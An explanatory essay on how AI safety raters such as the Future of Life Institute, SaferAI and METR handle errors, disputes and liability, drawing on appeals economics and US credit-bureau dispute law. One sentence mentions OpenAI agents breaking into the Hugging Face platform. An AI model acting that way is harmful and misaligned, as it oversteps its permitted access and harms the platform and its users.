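# Error correction, appeals and legal liability for organisations that rate AI developers on safety

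## Who rates AI developers, and how a rating can be wrong

AI safety raters are organisations that publish a grade, score or verdict on how the companies building advanced AI systems manage the dangers of those systems. Most are nonprofits or university groups, and most of the companies they rate (the rated parties) did not ask to be rated. Journalists and regulators read the ratings, and investors, insurers and businesses choosing a model to buy may read them too. A user of a rating is anyone who relies on it to make a decision.

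A rater makes a false accusation when it finds that a company broke a rule or pledge that the company kept, and it misses a violation when it fails to report one that the company broke. Both errors matter more now that legislators have started to write companies' own promises into law. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own published safety framework, though what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. A rater who writes that a company departed from its framework therefore comes close to alleging that it broke the law.

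### The raters

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), now in its fourth edition, gives nine companies letter grades in six domains, from current harms to governance. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff compile evidence from public documents, news reports, benchmark results and a company survey, which five of the nine companies answered. A panel of seven outside experts then assigns the grades. In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic came first with a C+ and the French company Mistral came last with an F. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it and must assume their official reports are truthful.

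Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) measures disclosure, which is narrower than safety. Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton scored 13 developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models that other products run on) against 100 indicators. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last at 14. The researchers ask each company to report on its own disclosures, but only 30% of the companies they approached in 2025 agreed, down from 74% the year before. For six companies, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers gathered the information themselves and used an AI agent to look for anything they had missed.

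The research nonprofit SaferAI scores safety frameworks, which set out how a company will identify and contain catastrophic risks. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI assessed 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, looking only at the text of each framework and not at anything else the company had published or done. Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere. For each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion, they published the score, the passages behind it, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, which is far more than most raters show. They also disclosed that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third.

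METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, reads a company's own risk report alongside non-public material and publishes a verdict on whether the report's claims hold up, rather than a grade. By November 2026 METR had published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Google, Meta and OpenAI as well. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would receive access similar to an employee's. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR kept the right to tell readers this.

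Some watchdogs track particular promises. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that OpenAI later subpoenaed, runs a Seoul Commitment Tracker, which rates companies on the pledges they made at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, a press release reprinted by Journal of Cyber Policy, describes ratings based on the policies companies had released by then.

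These raters sometimes disagree. SaferAI scored Meta (21%) a point above Google DeepMind (20%), while AI Lab Watch, another scoring project, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The Future of Life Institute also ranks Google DeepMind higher. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to what each project measures: Meta's framework makes more explicit commitments, but the other two projects also count things like published safety research. That seems right, so a disagreement between two raters is weak evidence that either has made a mistake.

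### Four kinds of error

A wrong fact is a statement that some record contradicts. The 2026 *AI Safety Index* contains a small one. OpenAI's average score is 2.28, which the scorecard lists as a C and the results text as a C+. The Future of Life Institute uses the American grade-point scale, on which a C+ is worth 2.3. Every other company in the table receives the highest letter grade whose value its average reaches, so the C is correct. The error matters little, except that someone quoting the results text would give OpenAI the same grade as Anthropic.

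An outdated fact was true when the rater collected it but no longer is. SaferAI's 34% for Anthropic refers to version 2.2 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. Anthropic released version 3 in February 2026, after the assessment had closed, as the paper notes in a footnote. The old score may be too generous to Anthropic, because the Future of Life Institute criticises version 3 for retreating from an earlier commitment to pause development. The institute's own grades are also becoming outdated. They use evidence up to June 3, 2026, so they leave out the July break-in by OpenAI agents at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, about which METR's president testified to the US Senate in September.

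It is harder to spot when a criterion is applied unevenly, because every individual statement can be accurate. The 2026 *AI Safety Index* added an indicator for military use of AI. The Future of Life Institute itself reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all dropped earlier bans on military work, and that xAI and Mistral were actively seeking defence partnerships. Yet the reviewers "weighed this explicitly only for Anthropic", citing its Pentagon work and a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab. This may have been justified, since the reported link to the strike was specific to Anthropic. Outsiders can't tell how the difference in treatment affected the grades, because reviewers choose their own weights for the indicators within a domain and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. Anthropic still received the highest grade in the domain containing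 the military indicator, a B-.

A contestable judgement is a conclusion that informed people could reject while accepting all the facts behind it. Mistral's objection to its F concerns such a judgement. The company told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*) that the Index penalises developers who release open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. It argues that customers can build in the safety controls their own setting requires, and that open scrutiny is a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe. The complaint has some basis, because one indicator assesses whether a company stops customers from removing safeguards through fine-tuning (further training of the model), and a company that hands over the model itself can hardly do that.

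Even so, the objection covers only part of the grade. The panel also marked Mistral down for weak results on safety benchmarks and for having no published safety framework, and Stelling and colleagues list Mistral among six companies that promised a framework at Seoul and had not produced one. But how heavily a panel should count open release against a developer depends on whether outside scrutiny removes more danger than free modification adds, and no document establishes which effect is larger. Axios also notes that several panel members are well known for their concern about advanced AI. A panel with other views could have read the same evidence sheets and graded Mistral less harshly without misstating anything.

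A company can prove that a rating contains a wrong fact, an outdated fact or an unevenly applied criterion by pointing to a record, a date or the rater's treatment of another company. The rater then has no good reason to refuse a correction. If the company disputes a judgement, both sides can only offer arguments. Such disputes are particularly hard to settle in AI safety because its methods are young. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify or falsify.

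One of METR's reviews contains both a factual correction and a separate judgment about the strength of the evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, relying mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model had reached the relevant threshold. METR (2026) found that one of the 16 had never directly answered the question, and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR also judged the survey too weak for how heavily Anthropic relied on it. For example, the lowest probability that staff could choose for the key question was "<50% chance", which could mean anything from no risk to nearly even odds.

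METR expected Anthropic to fix the count, and wrote a second version of its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* on that assumption. In that version, METR removed the complaint about the miscount and raised its rating for how clearly Anthropic presented its evidence from "significant issue" to "sufficient". METR still judged that evidence inadequate, though it agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence from elsewhere. Recounting the survey answers could not have changed METR's judgement of the evidence, but a better survey, or a good argument that the existing one was enough, might have.

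Factual errors are not always easy to separate from disagreements about judgement. Stelling and colleagues score a criterion at 25% if a framework "partially" addresses it and at 50% if it does so "moderately", and they accept that reasonable evaluators might differ over an ambiguous passage. A company that objects to a 25% may be pointing out a sentence the scorers missed, which is a factual matter, or asking them to read a sentence more generously, which is a matter of judgement. Often it will do both in the same letter. Evaluators still need judgement even when they have better access. After seeing extensive internal data in the autumn of 2026, METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure.

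### Disputes, corrections, appeals and replies

A dispute is a company's formal objection that its rating, or a fact behind it, is wrong. If the objection is right, the rater issues a correction, changing the statement and telling readers that it has done so. In an appeal, the company asks for a new decision on the outcome, preferably from someone who did not make the first one. A right of reply obliges the rater to publish the company's answer, with the rating or after it, but does not change the rating. Some raters also run a pre-publication factual check, showing the company the facts, and sometimes the score, so that it can point out errors.

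These remedies suit different mistakes. OpenAI's misprinted C+ needs only a correction, and the Future of Life Institute lists an e-mail address for corrections on the Index's web page. A criterion applied unevenly makes a better case for an appeal, because a second reader can compare the companies, and fixing the problem can change the scores of companies that never complained. SaferAI's scorers faced a version of this problem when companies updated their frameworks partway through the assessment. They re-scored the affected criteria, then checked the other companies' scores for consistency. For a contestable judgement, a chance to reply is often the most a company can reasonably expect. Mistral's reply reached the public through a news outlet.

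### Who can sue, and what due process means for a private rater

Two kinds of plaintiff can sue a rater. One is a rated party, which may sue because it considers its rating too harsh. It usually claims defamation, a false statement of fact that harms someone's reputation, so the difference between a wrong fact and a contestable judgement matters legally as well as editorially. A statement that asserts nothing that could be proved false in court is protected opinion and cannot support the claim.

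A user of a rating may sue because it was too lenient. An insurer might have priced a policy, or an investor bought shares, because of a good score, and then lost money when the developer turned out to be careless. Stelling and colleagues expect investors to use framework scores to assess their exposure to AI risk, and businesses that build on a model to use them to assess liabilities they might inherit.

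A single document can expose a rater to challenges from both the company it rates and outsiders such as investors. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company in Anthropic's position might object to the finding about the threshold, and if a disaster had followed, an investor might have based a legal claim on the finding that the risk was low.

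Companies that dislike a rating sometimes say that the rater denied them due process, a phrase they may be using more broadly than American law does. The Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution forbid the federal and state governments to take away life, liberty or property without due process of law, which usually means notice and a chance to be heard. These amendments bind governments, not private raters, so if an agency cancels a company's licence because of a poor grade from a nonprofit, the agency may owe the company a hearing but the nonprofit does not.

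For a private rater, "due process" means fair procedures it has chosen to offer, such as advance notice, written reasons, or review by someone new. A contract can make some of these obligatory, and can also give the rated company powers that go well beyond fairness. The pilot terms of METR's spring 2026 review gave Anthropic a general power to veto publication, which Anthropic did not use and which METR wants to drop from future agreements. A statute can also impose procedures on private bodies. For example, US federal law requires credit bureaus, which are private companies, to reinvestigate when someone disputes an entry in their own file.

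## What theory predicts about disputes, lawsuits and accuracy

A dispute process makes ratings more accurate only if the rater can tell good objections from bad ones. To see how much this matters, suppose a rater checks 1,000 pledges, of which companies have broken 200. It catches 90% of the broken pledges and wrongly reports a violation for 10% of the kept ones. That gives 180 true findings and 80 false ones, so only 69% of the published findings are right, even though the rater judged 90% of the pledges correctly. This is because companies kept four times as many pledges as they broke, which gave the rater more chances to make a false accusation than to miss a violation.

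If companies can dispute the findings against them, and the process overturns half of the false findings and none of the true ones, 82% of the remaining findings are right. But a company that did break its pledge may also win, through a clever reading of the wording or because the rater lacks the resources for a long dispute. If the process also overturns a fifth of the true findings, 78% of the remaining findings are right, and missed violations rise from 20 to 56.

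| | No disputes | Half of false findings overturned | Half of false and a fifth of true findings overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| True findings | 180 | 180 | 144 |
| False accusations | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Missed violations | 20 | 20 | 56 |
| All errors | 100 | 60 | 96 |
| Share of findings that are right | 69% | 82% | 78% |

The total number of errors hardly changes in the last column, because the process mostly replaces false accusations with missed violations. A rater could still present the result as a success, because the share of findings that are right rises from 69% to 78%. That share rises whenever disputes overturn a larger proportion of the false findings than of the true ones. If they overturned half of the false findings and 40% of the true ones, it would rise to 73%, while the rater missed 92 of the 200 broken pledges.

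### Who bothers to object

The economic case for hearing objections is that the rated developer often knows something the rater doesn't. Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, argues that appeals let a legal system use what the parties know about mistaken decisions. Appeals are cheap because the higher court hears only some cases, whereas making first decisions more accurate means spending more on every case.

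This works best if companies with a good case object and the others don't, so objecting has to cost something. Suppose that, as in the last column of the table, a wrongly accused company wins half the time and a rightly accused one wins a fifth of the time. If clearing its name is worth $1 million to a company, a dispute is worth $500,000 on average to the wrongly accused and $200,000 to the rightly accused. If a dispute costs $300,000 to prepare, only companies with a good case will object. But if clearing their names is worth $100 million to them, all companies will object at that cost. The largest AI developers are probably in that position, so a rater can learn little about whether a finding is wrong from their decision to dispute it.

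The rater then has to sort strong appeals from weak ones itself. *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (Shavell 2010) models this choice and concludes that appeals with little chance of success should not go ahead, those with a middling chance should first pass a short review that decides whether to hear them, and the most promising should go straight to a hearing. A company that can show that the rater misquoted a document would go straight to a hearing, but one that merely thinks its grade is too low would not.

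### One-sided correction

In the pledge example, nobody disputes the 20 missed violations because the companies that know about them benefit from the mistake. Companies likewise complain about scores that are too low but not about scores that are too high, so corrections push scores upward even when every correction is justified.

Suppose that ten companies all deserve 50 points out of 100, but the rater gives five of them 40 and the other five 60, so the average score is still 50. Four of the underrated companies complain, prove their case and move up to 50. The average score rises to 54, even though every correction was justified. The average error falls from 10 points to 6, so the ratings become both more accurate and more lenient. The fifth underrated company, which perhaps had no staff to spare for a complaint, now trails four equally deserving companies by 10 points and the other five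 by 20.

A rater can counter this by letting others challenge ratings they think are too high. Rival developers have a motive to challenge and often have the expertise, though they also have a motive to exaggerate. The rated developer's own employees may know more than anyone, but speaking up is riskier for them.

Random rechecks need no challenger, but they find few mistakes for the effort. In the example, the rater originally cleared 740 pledges, of which companies had broken 20, so it would have to recheck 37 on average to find one missed violation. It would find mistakes far more often by rechecking the findings it had overturned. The last column of the table has 76 of these, and in 36 of them the company had broken its pledge. Random checks are still worth some effort because they can estimate how often the rater is too lenient, which a count of successful disputes can't do.

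### Giving way to avoid a complaint

The prospect of complaints can also distort ratings. Prendergast (2003), in *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*, considers officials whose superiors rely on complaints from the public to find out about bad decisions. These officials can avoid complaints by giving people what they ask for, even when they shouldn't have it. Prendergast shows that an agency with this problem may do better to ignore some legitimate complaints, delay decisions, or bias its oversight against the people who complain. Similarly, a rater that counted every company objection against the analyst responsible would tempt analysts to give companies the ratings they want. It could reduce that temptation, with fewer drawbacks than those measures, by counting only the objections that turned out to be right.

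The economics paper *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* models well-meaning regulators who want to avoid public embarrassment. They make inefficient decisions to keep interest groups quiet and hide their own mistakes. In an earlier version, firms publicise the flaws in decisions that go against them, and regulators who will soon need another job respond by ruling in the firms' favour more often. The paper tests the theory on the state commissions that set electricity prices in the United States. Where commissioners served longer terms, they reviewed prices more often and households paid less for electricity. That fits the theory, though states with long terms may differ from the others in ways that also affect prices. If the theory also applies to organisations that rate AI developers, those most likely to give way are the ones that depend on a series of short grants, or whose analysts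 hope to work for the companies they rate.

### Who can sue, and which way the rater leans

Lawsuits can push a rater towards harsher or more lenient ratings. Let p be the rater's estimate of the probability that a company is careless. Let H be the rater's loss if a harsh rating it publishes proves wrong, and L its loss if a lenient one does. The expected loss is (1 − p) × H from a harsh rating and p × L from a lenient one. A rater that wants only to minimise its expected loss will therefore publish the harsh rating when p is greater than H / (H + L).

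If the two mistakes cost the same, the rater calls a company careless once it thinks the company is more likely careless than careful. A free public rater mainly fears the company it criticises, because its readers have paid nothing and have no contract with it. If H is four times L, it will not call the company careless until it is 80% sure. A rater whose users can sue, for instance because they bought its reports to price insurance, is readier to call a company careless. If L is four times H, it will do so even when it thinks the company is 79% likely to be careful.

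Either threshold could be right, depending on how much harm each mistake does. If praising a careless AI developer did four times as much harm as condemning a careful one, 20% would be the right place to draw the line. But lawsuits don't set H and L according to that harm. A false accusation hurts one company, which knows about it at once and has lawyers. The harm from a missed violation might be far greater, but it could fall years later on people who never saw the rating and could not sue over it. The threat of a defamation suit therefore pushes a free public rater towards leniency, as one-sided correction does.

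Making the rater equally liable to both sides would bring the threshold back to 50%, but the rater can also decline to publish. Suppose either mistake would cost it $1 million. For a company it thinks equally likely to be careful or careless, the expected cost of any verdict is $500,000. For a company it is 95% sure about, the expected cost is $50,000. As liability rises, the rater will first stop publishing verdicts on the companies it is least sure about, which may be the ones readers most need help with.

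Financial raters have refused to publish when their legal liability increased. *A Strict Liability Regime for Rating Agencies* (Pacces and Romano, 2015) describes what happened when Congress removed one of the liability exemptions for US credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay, in 2010. The agencies refused to be named as experts in the sales documents for securities backed by pools of loans. Because the rules required those documents to include ratings, the market froze until the regulator waived the requirement.

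### Models of liability and reputation

Most formal work on rater liability concerns credit rating agencies. Borrowers usually pay for their own ratings and can take their business elsewhere, which gives an agency a reason to be lenient. Lawsuits by investors might correct that leniency, but can also overcorrect it. In their 2011 paper *Credit Ratings and Litigation Risk*, Anand Goel and Anjan Thakor model an agency whose liability rises only for ratings that later seem too high. Their main result, as Pacces and Romano quote it, is that the agency biases its ratings further downward in response.

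The result depends on one-sided penalties, and Dimitrov, Palia and Tang explain in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* why rating agencies tend to face them. Investors or regulators may take legal action when a borrower rated safe defaults, but they are unlikely to object when a borrower rated risky stays solvent. Much the same would hold for an AI safety rater whose users could sue. A catastrophe at a developer with a good grade would be hard to miss, whereas a developer with a poor grade that never had one might have been lucky.

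Reputation can have the same effect as one-sided liability. Dimitrov and colleagues draw on a 2001 model by Stephen Morris in which an adviser fears that a policymaker will take honest advice as a sign of prejudice. The adviser gives the acceptable answer whatever the evidence, and the policymaker, who understands this, learns nothing from it. Similarly, if agencies downgrade borrowers to protect themselves, investors will pay less attention to downgrades. An AI rater whose readers suspected it of being too friendly with the companies would have a motive to grade harshly, which would make its harsh grades less informative.

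Dimitrov and colleagues contrast this with a more hopeful hypothesis, that the threat of penalties makes agencies investigate more thoroughly and supervise their analysts better. Both effects could occur at once, so we can't tell from theory alone which is larger, but their corporate bond data fit the pessimistic account better.

Pacces and Romano also object to making agencies liable for negligence, because nobody can clearly define a careful rating process. Agencies then protect themselves by following mechanical checks, and their ratings become more cautious and less informative. Pacces and Romano propose instead that an agency should pay whenever a borrower it rated defaults, regardless of the rating or how careful the agency was. A cap based on the agency's income and the rating it gave would limit the payment. The agency could choose how much liability to accept, and the rules would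 shield it from economy-wide crises.

That scheme would be hard to transfer to AI safety. Pacces and Romano call a letter grade accurate if borrowers with that grade default about as often as the grade implies, for example between 0.02% and 0.06% of the time. A C+ for safety implies no such frequency, and catastrophes at AI developers are too rare to measure one. Credit raters also have a source of discipline in market prices. *Credit Ratings and Market Information* (Piccolo and Shapiro, 2022) models investors who trade on credit risk after a rating appears. In the model, a more informative price makes the agency's errors easier to see, which gives the agency more reason to be accurate. AI raters lack this discipline because no market of similar depth prices the risk that a developer's safeguards will fail.

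The scale a rater uses can also affect whether it inflates its ratings. *Information reliability and welfare* models an agency that cares about both borrowers and investors. The agency would like to inflate its ratings somewhat, but would rather be unbiased than inflate them past a certain point. In this model, coarse grades prevent inflation. An agency with a fine scale could raise every score slightly, but one with only a few grades would have to move a borrower up a whole grade, which is more inflation than it wants. By the same reasoning, it is easier to persuade a rater to raise a percentage slightly than to raise a letter grade. However, letter grades give companies just below a boundary a lot to gain from a dispute.

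### Deterring mistakes before anyone objects

The best argument for an open dispute process is that a rater who expects objections will take more care. *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (Shavell, 2006) makes this argument for courts and private decision-makers. The threat of appeal improves first decisions, and it takes few resources when adjudicators can foresee and avoid decisions that would provoke an appeal. In the pledge example, suppose the prospect of disputes led the rater to check more carefully, cutting its rate of false accusations from 10% to 5%. It would publish 40 false findings instead of 80, and 82% of its findings would be right before it heard any objections.

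The prospect of an appeal can also make people careless. Feess and Sarel discuss a 2014 model by Chopard and colleagues in which judges care about the final outcome as well as their reputations. Such judges may put in less effort because they expect the appeal court to catch their errors, much as people pay less attention to spelling when they have auto-correct. If a rater slackened in this way and its rate of false accusations doubled from 10% to 20%, it would publish 160 false findings. Disputes that overturned half of them would leave 80, the same number as if the rate had stayed at 10% and there had been no disputes. Nonprofit raters probably care a good deal about the final outcome, so this risk applies to them. A reversal damages a rater's reputation only if readers hear about it, so the prospect of one does little to deter carelessness in a rater that quietly edits its website.

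Shavell's argument is also hard to apply to ratings for another reason. In an ordinary civil case, either side can usually appeal if it loses, so a judge has reason to avoid mistakes against either one. If only the rated company can object, a rater can avoid having its findings overturned either by checking more carefully or by accusing fewer companies, and accusing fewer companies takes less work.

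Harsh penalties for error can also delay corrections. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh study how to pay a credit rating agency when nobody can observe how hard it works. The best contract rewards the agency both for getting its first rating right and for revising it later, but these aims conflict because a revision reveals that the first rating was wrong. The agency is therefore slow to admit its mistakes. An AI safety rater would have the same reason to wait if its funders or critics treated each published correction as proof of incompetence.

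## The dispute and correction duties of US credit bureaus

Federal law usually gives US credit bureaus 30 days to deal with a dispute. The bureaus compile files on people's debts, whether or not those people want a file, and sell reports to lenders, insurers, landlords and employers. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, which Congress passed in 1970 and has amended many times, sets out how careful the bureaus must be and what they must do when someone objects. It also shields them from some lawsuits that other publishers face.

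A bureau's duties start before anyone complains. The U.S. Code's *§ 1681e* (2023) requires a bureau that prepares a report to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" of the information about the person. Because the duty is to follow reasonable procedures, a single wrong entry doesn't by itself put a bureau in breach. Someone who sues over the entry has to show that the procedures were at fault.

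### One wrong debt, step by step

Suppose Daniel Ortiz applies for a car loan and learns that his credit report lists an unpaid hospital bill of $900. The patient was his father, who has the same name. A debt collector supplied the entry, so the collector is the furnisher. Ortiz disputes the entry in writing to the bureau and encloses a letter from the hospital giving the patient's date of birth. The bureau receives the dispute on April 1.

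The U.S. Code's *§ 1681i. Procedure in case of disputed accuracy* requires the bureau to carry out a reasonable reinvestigation, free of charge, by the end of April. If Ortiz sends additional relevant evidence during the month, the bureau may take up to 15 extra days, unless it has already found the entry to be wrong or unverifiable. Before the 1996 amendments, a bureau only had to act "within a reasonable period of time". In 2003 Congress added that the reinvestigation itself must be reasonable and must aim to find out whether the entry is inaccurate.

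The bureau may drop a dispute that it reasonably considers frivolous or irrelevant. This includes one with too little information to investigate, such as a note from Ortiz saying only that his report is wrong. The bureau must still write to him within five business days, give its reasons and tell him what information it needs.

Ortiz has sent good evidence, and the bureau must notify the collector within five business days and pass on everything relevant that he provided. Bureaus usually do this through an automated system that turns the objection into a standard code, with a field for a message, and a lot of detail can be lost. The collector might learn only that Ortiz denies the account is his. A collector that looks no further will open the account, see that a Daniel Ortiz owes $900, and confirm the entry. The hospital's letter would have shown that its records concern another man.

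The collector also has duties under the U.S. Code's *§ 1681s–2*. It must investigate the dispute, review what the bureau sent, and answer before the bureau's deadline. If it finds that the debt isn't Ortiz's, it must also tell any other nationwide bureau it reported the debt to. The nationwide bureaus must run an automated system for sharing such corrections, so Ortiz shouldn't have to file a new dispute with each of them.

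After the reinvestigation, the bureau must correct or delete the entry if it is wrong or incomplete, or if the bureau can't verify it. So Ortiz's dispute succeeds even if the collector has only lost its records. The bureau then has five business days to send him the result and a revised report. If he asks, it must explain how it checked the entry and name the furnisher it contacted. He can also have the bureau notify anyone he names who received the old report within the past six months, or within the past two years for employment purposes.

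The bureau can restore a deleted entry only if the collector certifies that the entry is complete and accurate, and it must tell Ortiz within five business days of doing so. The bureau must also have procedures to stop the entry from reappearing by accident, for instance when the collector sends its next batch of data.

If the bureau sides with the collector, Ortiz can file a statement of dispute. The bureau may limit the statement to 100 words if it helps him write a clear summary. In later reports that contain the debt, the bureau must note that he disputes it and include his statement or an accurate summary, unless it has reasonable grounds to think the statement is frivolous. This gives Ortiz a right of reply, but the debt stays on his file and each lender decides whom to believe.

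### How reinvestigations go wrong

Some furnishers have made the mistake of checking disputed entries only against their own records. Gansborg (2026), in *Fair Credit Reporting Act Disputes*, describes a debt collector that reported a man as owing 19 medical debts that belonged to his father. He disputed them repeatedly, but the collector kept verifying them without reviewing the message fields that came with the disputes, even though the two men had different identifying information. A jury awarded him $80,000 in actual damages and $700,000 in punitive damages, and the court reduced the punitive damages to $475,000.

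In another of Gansborg's cases, *Daugherty v. Ocwen*, a borrower had caught up on a mortgage, but one of two duplicate entries still showed the loan in foreclosure. Over 17 months, a credit bureau sent the company handling the loan 23 requests to verify the account. The company confirmed the false information or corrected only part of it. It kept treating the requests as questions about whose account it was, although the dispute code was for a challenge to the account's status and payment history. It also handled each request separately, so it never noticed that it was getting the same complaint repeatedly. The jury awarded about $6,000 in compensation and $2.5 million in punitive damages, and an appeals court cut the punitive damages to $600,000.

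A bureau can also be too quick to delete disputed entries. If it deletes one within three business days, the Act excuses it from notifying the furnisher and from several of the notices it would otherwise owe the person. That gets people like Ortiz a quick result, but it can make deletion less work than finding out what happened. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal agency that enforces the Act, said that some credit bureaus had ignored the results of their own investigations and deleted disputed accounts instead of correcting them. If an AI rater deleted every finding in the earlier pledge example, it would remove all 80 false accusations, but also all 180 true findings.

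### The legal bargain

Ortiz can sue a bureau that breaks these rules. The U.S. Code's *§ 1681n. Civil liability for willful noncompliance* covers wilful breaches, and § 1681o covers negligent ones. For a negligent breach, he can recover his actual losses and his legal costs. For a wilful one, he can recover either his actual losses or between $100 and $1,000, plus his legal costs, and the court may add punitive damages. He must sue within two years of discovering the breach and within five years of the breach. If either side files a claim or motion in bad faith and loses on it, the court must make that side pay the other's legal fees for responding.

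He can also sue the collector, but only if he took his dispute to the bureau first. Private people can enforce the collector's duty to investigate disputes that come through a bureau. Only federal and state officials can enforce its general duty to supply accurate information, or its duties when someone complains to it directly.

In return, the bureaus received protection from other lawsuits. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 1681h. Conditions and form of disclosure to consumers*, a person generally can't sue a bureau, a furnisher or a user of a report for defamation, invasion of privacy or negligence over information disclosed under the Act's rules. This qualified immunity doesn't cover false information supplied with malice or wilful intent to injure the person. Without the immunity, people could use the files that bureaus show them as evidence in a defamation suit.

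The immunity removes ordinary negligence claims but leaves claims for negligently breaking the Act's own rules. So if the collector's mistake was honest, Ortiz can't win damages for the false entry as such, but he can for a careless reinvestigation. In terms of the earlier model of a rater's incentives, the Act reduces what a rater can expect to owe in damages for an honest false accusation and increases what it can expect to owe for ignoring an objection to it. That seems a sensible way to discourage carelessness without making bureaus afraid to report bad debts, though it doesn't show that the Act has made credit files accurate.

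### Who has suffered enough harm to sue

A breach of the Act doesn't by itself entitle someone to damages in federal court. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), 8,185 people sued a credit bureau as a group because it had placed misleading alerts in their files labelling them as potential terrorists. They argued that TransUnion had failed to follow reasonable procedures. TransUnion had sent reports containing the alerts to other businesses for 1,853 of them. The Supreme Court compared the injury to those 1,853 people to defamation and allowed only them to pursue this claim.

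TransUnion had sent no reports on the other 6,332 people to another business during the relevant period, so the Supreme Court ruled that they hadn't shown concrete harm and couldn't sue over the alerts. The whole group also complained about the format of TransUnion's letters to them, but only Ramirez showed that the format had harmed him. The justices split 5–4, according to SCOTUSblog's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*, and Justice Thomas, a conservative, wrote a dissent that three liberal justices joined.

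The decision reduced the potential damages. A wilful breach carries damages of $100 to $1,000 per person, which would total $0.8 million to $8.2 million for all 8,185 people but $0.2 million to $1.9 million for the 1,853, before any punitive damages. The ruling restricts only federal courts, and the Act also allows suits in other courts, so some of the people it excluded may have been able to sue there.

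A safety rating of an AI developer is usually public from the start, so the developer would rarely have trouble showing that an error in it reached other people. An error in a draft that only the developer has seen is more like an alert that TransUnion kept on file but never sent to anyone else.

### The 2022 guidance and its withdrawal

The Act requires a "reasonable" reinvestigation and the forwarding of "all relevant information", but it doesn't define either phrase. Some companies had refused to investigate until people supplied extra items, such as a recent copy of their credit report or the company's own form. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-07* (2022), the CFPB warned that companies couldn't add conditions that weren't in the Act or its regulations.

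The circular also covered evidence lost in the automated system. A bureau didn't have to forward original documents, but the CFPB thought a bureau would struggle to prove that it had sent all relevant information if it left out images of key evidence, such as a bank statement or a creditor's letter. In an example it cited from Federal Trade Commission staff, someone disputes a record of late payments and encloses cancelled cheques, and the bureau breaks the law if it tells the lender only that the person disputes their payment history. On that reading, the bureau in the Ortiz example would have had to send the hospital's letter along with the code.

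The CFPB withdrew the circular on May 12, 2025, after the change of administration. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* also lists two older bulletins, from 2013 and 2014, on how furnishers should investigate disputes. All three were among 67 guidance documents that the agency withdrew that day, though it said the withdrawals were not necessarily final. Kuehn, Nicholls and Sarvadi (2026), in *Fair Credit Reporting Act Regulatory Update*, report that the CFPB withdrew almost all of its guidance on the Act. An exception was a 2022 opinion on facially false data, meaning entries that plainly can't be true.

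None of this changed the Act, so the 30-day limit and the duty to forward all relevant information still stand. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in consumer lawsuits. But the regulator no longer has a current statement that a bureau forwarding only a code is probably breaking the law.

In October 2025 the CFPB's *Fair Credit Reporting Act; Preemption of State Laws* (2025) also replaced the agency's earlier, narrower view of when the Act overrides state law with the position that it generally does. This would leave states less room to add their own protections. Since February 2026 the agency has told people to dispute an entry with the credit bureau before complaining to the agency, and to wait up to 45 days for an answer, according to *CFPB Tightens Complaint Portal Rules for Credit Report Disputes* (2026). Orrick's *CFPB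 rescinds 2020 advisory opinion on special purpose credit programs* (2026) explains that a further withdrawal in June 2026 concerned lending programmes for groups with particular social needs, not disputes.

Enforcement has weakened but not stopped. The law firm Goodwin counts six credit reporting cases that the CFPB dropped in 2025. In early 2026 the agency was still suing Experian, alleging that the credit bureau had failed to notify furnishers of disputes in more than two million cases and had relied on furnishers' automated answers when it had reason to doubt them. In January 2025, shortly before the change of administration, Equifax agreed to pay a $15 million penalty over similar failings, including deferring too much to furnishers.

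### What carries over to AI ratings

The Act protects individuals, so an AI company has no rights under it. OpenAI or Mistral could not use it to demand a reinvestigation of a grade. The Act's immunity doesn't cover organisations that rate AI companies either, so the Act would not prevent a company from suing one for defamation.

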